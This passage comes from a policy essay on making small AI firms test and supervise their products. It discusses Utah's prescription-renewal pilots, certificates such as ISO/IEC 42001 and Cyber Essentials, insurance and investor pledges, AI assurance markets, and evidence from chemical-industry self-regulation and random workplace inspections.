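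The scheme's samples are small for a safety test. If 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong, a physician who reads a monthly sample of 100 will find one mistake on average, and none in about a third of months. That may be acceptable for acne creams. Utah demands more of Legion Health, whose system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

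Doctors have objected to this approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose system also renews prescriptions, complaining that nobody had consulted the board. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. The board has since formed an AI working group that reviews proposals, and the state has tightened the terms. To qualify for the second stage, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total.

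A state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla system might count as a medical device and need federal permission.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that such pilots let a state measure a tool's results and settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong, which is a good reason to run them. Nolla's pilot runs until October 2027, so its results are not in yet. Utah will learn how one company behaves under close supervision, but the company may behave differently afterwards.

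Utah could impose these safeguards because Nolla needed a waiver from the state. The appointment firm needs no licence to book appointments, so a regulator has no waiver to offer it. A clinic could still require similar checks in its contract with the firm. A receptionist would approve each of the assistant's first 100 calendar changes, then check every change at the end of the day, and later check only a sample.

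### Questionnaires and certificates

Large customers often send software suppliers a questionnaire before buying. In England, for example, health service buyers use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security and ease of use. Small suppliers must complete the same form as large ones, and for clinical safety they must name a qualified clinician and keep a hazard log.

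This pressure reaches small AI firms, but researchers have not shown that AI questionnaires make products safer. A supplier can answer that it red teams its product after only an afternoon of testing, and smaller customers may not know what to ask. A market study for the UK government found that buyers' poor understanding of AI's risks, and of the value of independent checks, limits demand for such checks. In the UK, 55% of small businesses now use AI, up from 20% in 2023 (Clark, 2026, *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms*). The Federation of Small Businesses wants AI providers to supply model cards, which would let these customers compare products without each writing its own questionnaire.

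A certificate can replace some of the questions. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and set up a process for correcting problems. Firms of any size can apply for certification, and some AI startups advertise it to business customers. The audit covers the organisation's management rather than the performance of its products, so a certified firm may still sell a faulty product, such as an assistant that cancels the wrong appointments.

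Nobody has yet measured how ISO/IEC 42001 affects AI firms' conduct, but researchers have studied ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching certified ones with similar uncertified ones. Certified companies survived more often and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so this is only weak evidence that better management also improves safety slightly.

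### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, comes closer to what a small AI firm might need. It requires five technical measures: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access controls, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a firm answers questions about itself and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the firm's computers. Some government contracts require a certificate.

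The measures themselves seem sound. Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University examined 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, using the networks of real small and medium-sized firms as cases. They predicted that the five measures would fully or partly deal with more than 99% of the weaknesses if a firm carried them out properly.

The scheme's promoters often point out that organisations with the measures in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But careful firms are more likely to get certified in the first place. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim a year per 100 firms and careless ones make 10, with or without a certificate. If every certified firm is careful and only a tenth of the others are, the certified firms will make 89% fewer claims even though the certificate has prevented none. The 92% figure may reflect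 some benefit from the scheme, but we can't tell from it how much.

The wealth manager St. James's Place provides somewhat better evidence because it required the small advice firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, so the certified firms were not just the careful ones. It then reported about 80% fewer security incidents. However, there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved its security in other ways at the same time.

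Few firms join Cyber Essentials without such pressure. In the UK government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, 3% of businesses said they followed the scheme, ten years after its launch. An AI version could start with equally basic measures, such as limiting permissions, keeping a working off switch and retesting after each change. Most firms that joined would probably do so because their customers required it.

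### Insurers and investors

Requiring insurance could give a small firm a financial reason to test its system when liability alone does not. The appointment firm is worth $400,000, so it would bear only a fifth of a $2 million harm. Spending $25,000 on red teaming would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 3% to 1%, but would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $8,000 a year. Suppose the law made the firm liable for the whole harm and required it to insure against it. Red teaming would then cut the insurer's expected payout from $60,000 a year to $20,000. If the insurer passed on the difference, the firm would save $40,000 a year in premiums, more than the tests cost.

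This works only if the insurer can tell serious red teaming from superficial red teaming. Otherwise it has to charge firms the same premium however well they test, which removes the insurance incentive to test well. A premium of tens of thousands of dollars might also make the product too expensive to sell.

Insurers have begun to change their terms. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A small firm may therefore find that its ordinary liability policy no longer covers its main product. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. There is no published evidence that either change has made small AI firms more careful, and experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. In 2021 researchers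 at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that it had improved firms' security less than policymakers had hoped.

Investors can influence a startup earlier, when it has few customers and no insurer has assessed it. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, published voluntary AI commitments that more than 35 venture capital firms signed. They agreed to encourage the startups they fund to assess risks, test their products and be open about how they work. But investors who ignore the commitments face no penalty, nobody publishes how the startups behave, and researchers have not tested whether the signatories' companies do more safety work than others. Investors also want startups to grow quickly, so they may be reluctant to delay a launch.

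### Finding a competent checker

Customers, insurers and investors rarely test an AI product themselves, so they depend on assurance, which means independent checking that gives others grounds to trust a system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Companies that independently check other companies' systems make up only a small part of that market.

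The roadmap describes a market in which buyers cannot easily tell good work from bad. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, it reports that the standards checkers should meet are still unclear, that the UK's national accreditation body does not accredit the existing certificates, and that qualified people are hard to find. Checkers also struggle to get information from the companies they assess, as the testers in Singapore did.

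The British government decided it was too early to accredit the checking firms, because nobody could yet write general requirements for a competent AI assurance firm. It chose to develop the profession first, starting with a group of interested organisations and a skills framework, according to Wiggin (2025). Singapore went ahead with accreditation in May 2026. If Britain was right, Singapore's early certificates may be poor evidence of quality, but a small firm choosing a tester in the meantime would have nothing else to judge by.

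Imperial College London found that buyers in the defence and security sector were confused about what the checkers offered. The appointment firm could easily make the mistake of buying a review of its paperwork when it needed somebody to test its assistant by attacking it.

### Pledges without penalties

Two studies from other industries help show when outside pressure changes conduct. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and American chemical companies lost public trust. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

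*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using figures on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more for their type of business were more likely to join. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership to look responsible without improving their practices, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions.

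Companies chose whether to join, so members' slower progress could have other causes. Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to correct for this, estimated that the programme raised pollution at members' plants by about 16% but reduced accidents there by about 69%. One possible explanation is that accidents damage the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary pledge may do much more to prevent AI failures that are expensive for the firm, such as an assistant losing bookings, than to prevent harm to other people.

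### Random inspections

California's workplace safety regulator selects some inspections at random within dangerous industries. Inspectors can fine employers and order them to correct hazards. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In the following years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

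Employers were chosen for inspection at random, so this is much stronger evidence than the Responsible Care studies or the mixed results on confidential consultation. It does not show whether employers responded to the fines, to what the inspectors pointed out, or to the worry that the inspectors might come back.

Random checks could also make a customer's demand harder to fake. In the earlier example, a firm that ran the rude prompts to win a clinic's contract gained $16,000 more than one that did real red teaming. Let r be the yearly chance that somebody checks the firm's work and P what the firm loses if the work is fake, including lost contracts. Real red teaming pays better if

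rP > $16,000.

If a tester checks one firm in ten each year, the loss has to exceed $160,000. The firm cannot lose more than the $400,000 it is worth, so no penalty would be enough if the tester checked fewer than one firm in 25 each year. A group of clinics could write such checks into its contracts without waiting for a law.

An inspector needs something definite to check, though. For example, a missing guard on a saw breaks a written rule. An AI inspector could just as easily see that an assistant has access to records it doesn't need, but would have no agreed limit on the share of messages about symptoms the assistant may mishandle.

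### Fixed costs and scaled duties

The main objection to all these requirements is that they cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news article, gives an estimate of about €29,300 a year to comply with the EU's duties for one high-risk system. To recover this, a supplier with 20 clinics would have to charge each of them an extra €1,465 a year, while one with 2,000 clinics would need less than €15 from each. The small supplier may close or sell itself to the large one, and its customers may not be any safer.

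Something like this happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. Websites may have trusted large suppliers more to comply, although the law was not intended to favour them.

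Legislators do not have to impose the same duties on everyone. The EU act varies them by type of use and gives small firms simpler paperwork, while Utah loosens its restrictions on a product as evidence builds up. The Californian inspections also suggest that enforcement need not reduce employment. However, the inspected employers already had to follow the safety rules, so the study did not measure what the rules themselves cost.

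A supplier's headcount is also an imperfect basis for scaling requirements, because a small firm can serve hundreds of clinics and a missed emergency harms a patient just as much whatever the supplier's size. It would be better to scale requirements by how many people a product affects and how much damage it could do. A fair rule would require inexpensive precautions from every supplier, such as an off switch, limited permissions and reports of serious errors, and expensive independent tests only for products that could badly hurt someone. If a small supplier cannot afford the test, a government can help pay for it, which protects competition without exposing patients to an untested product.
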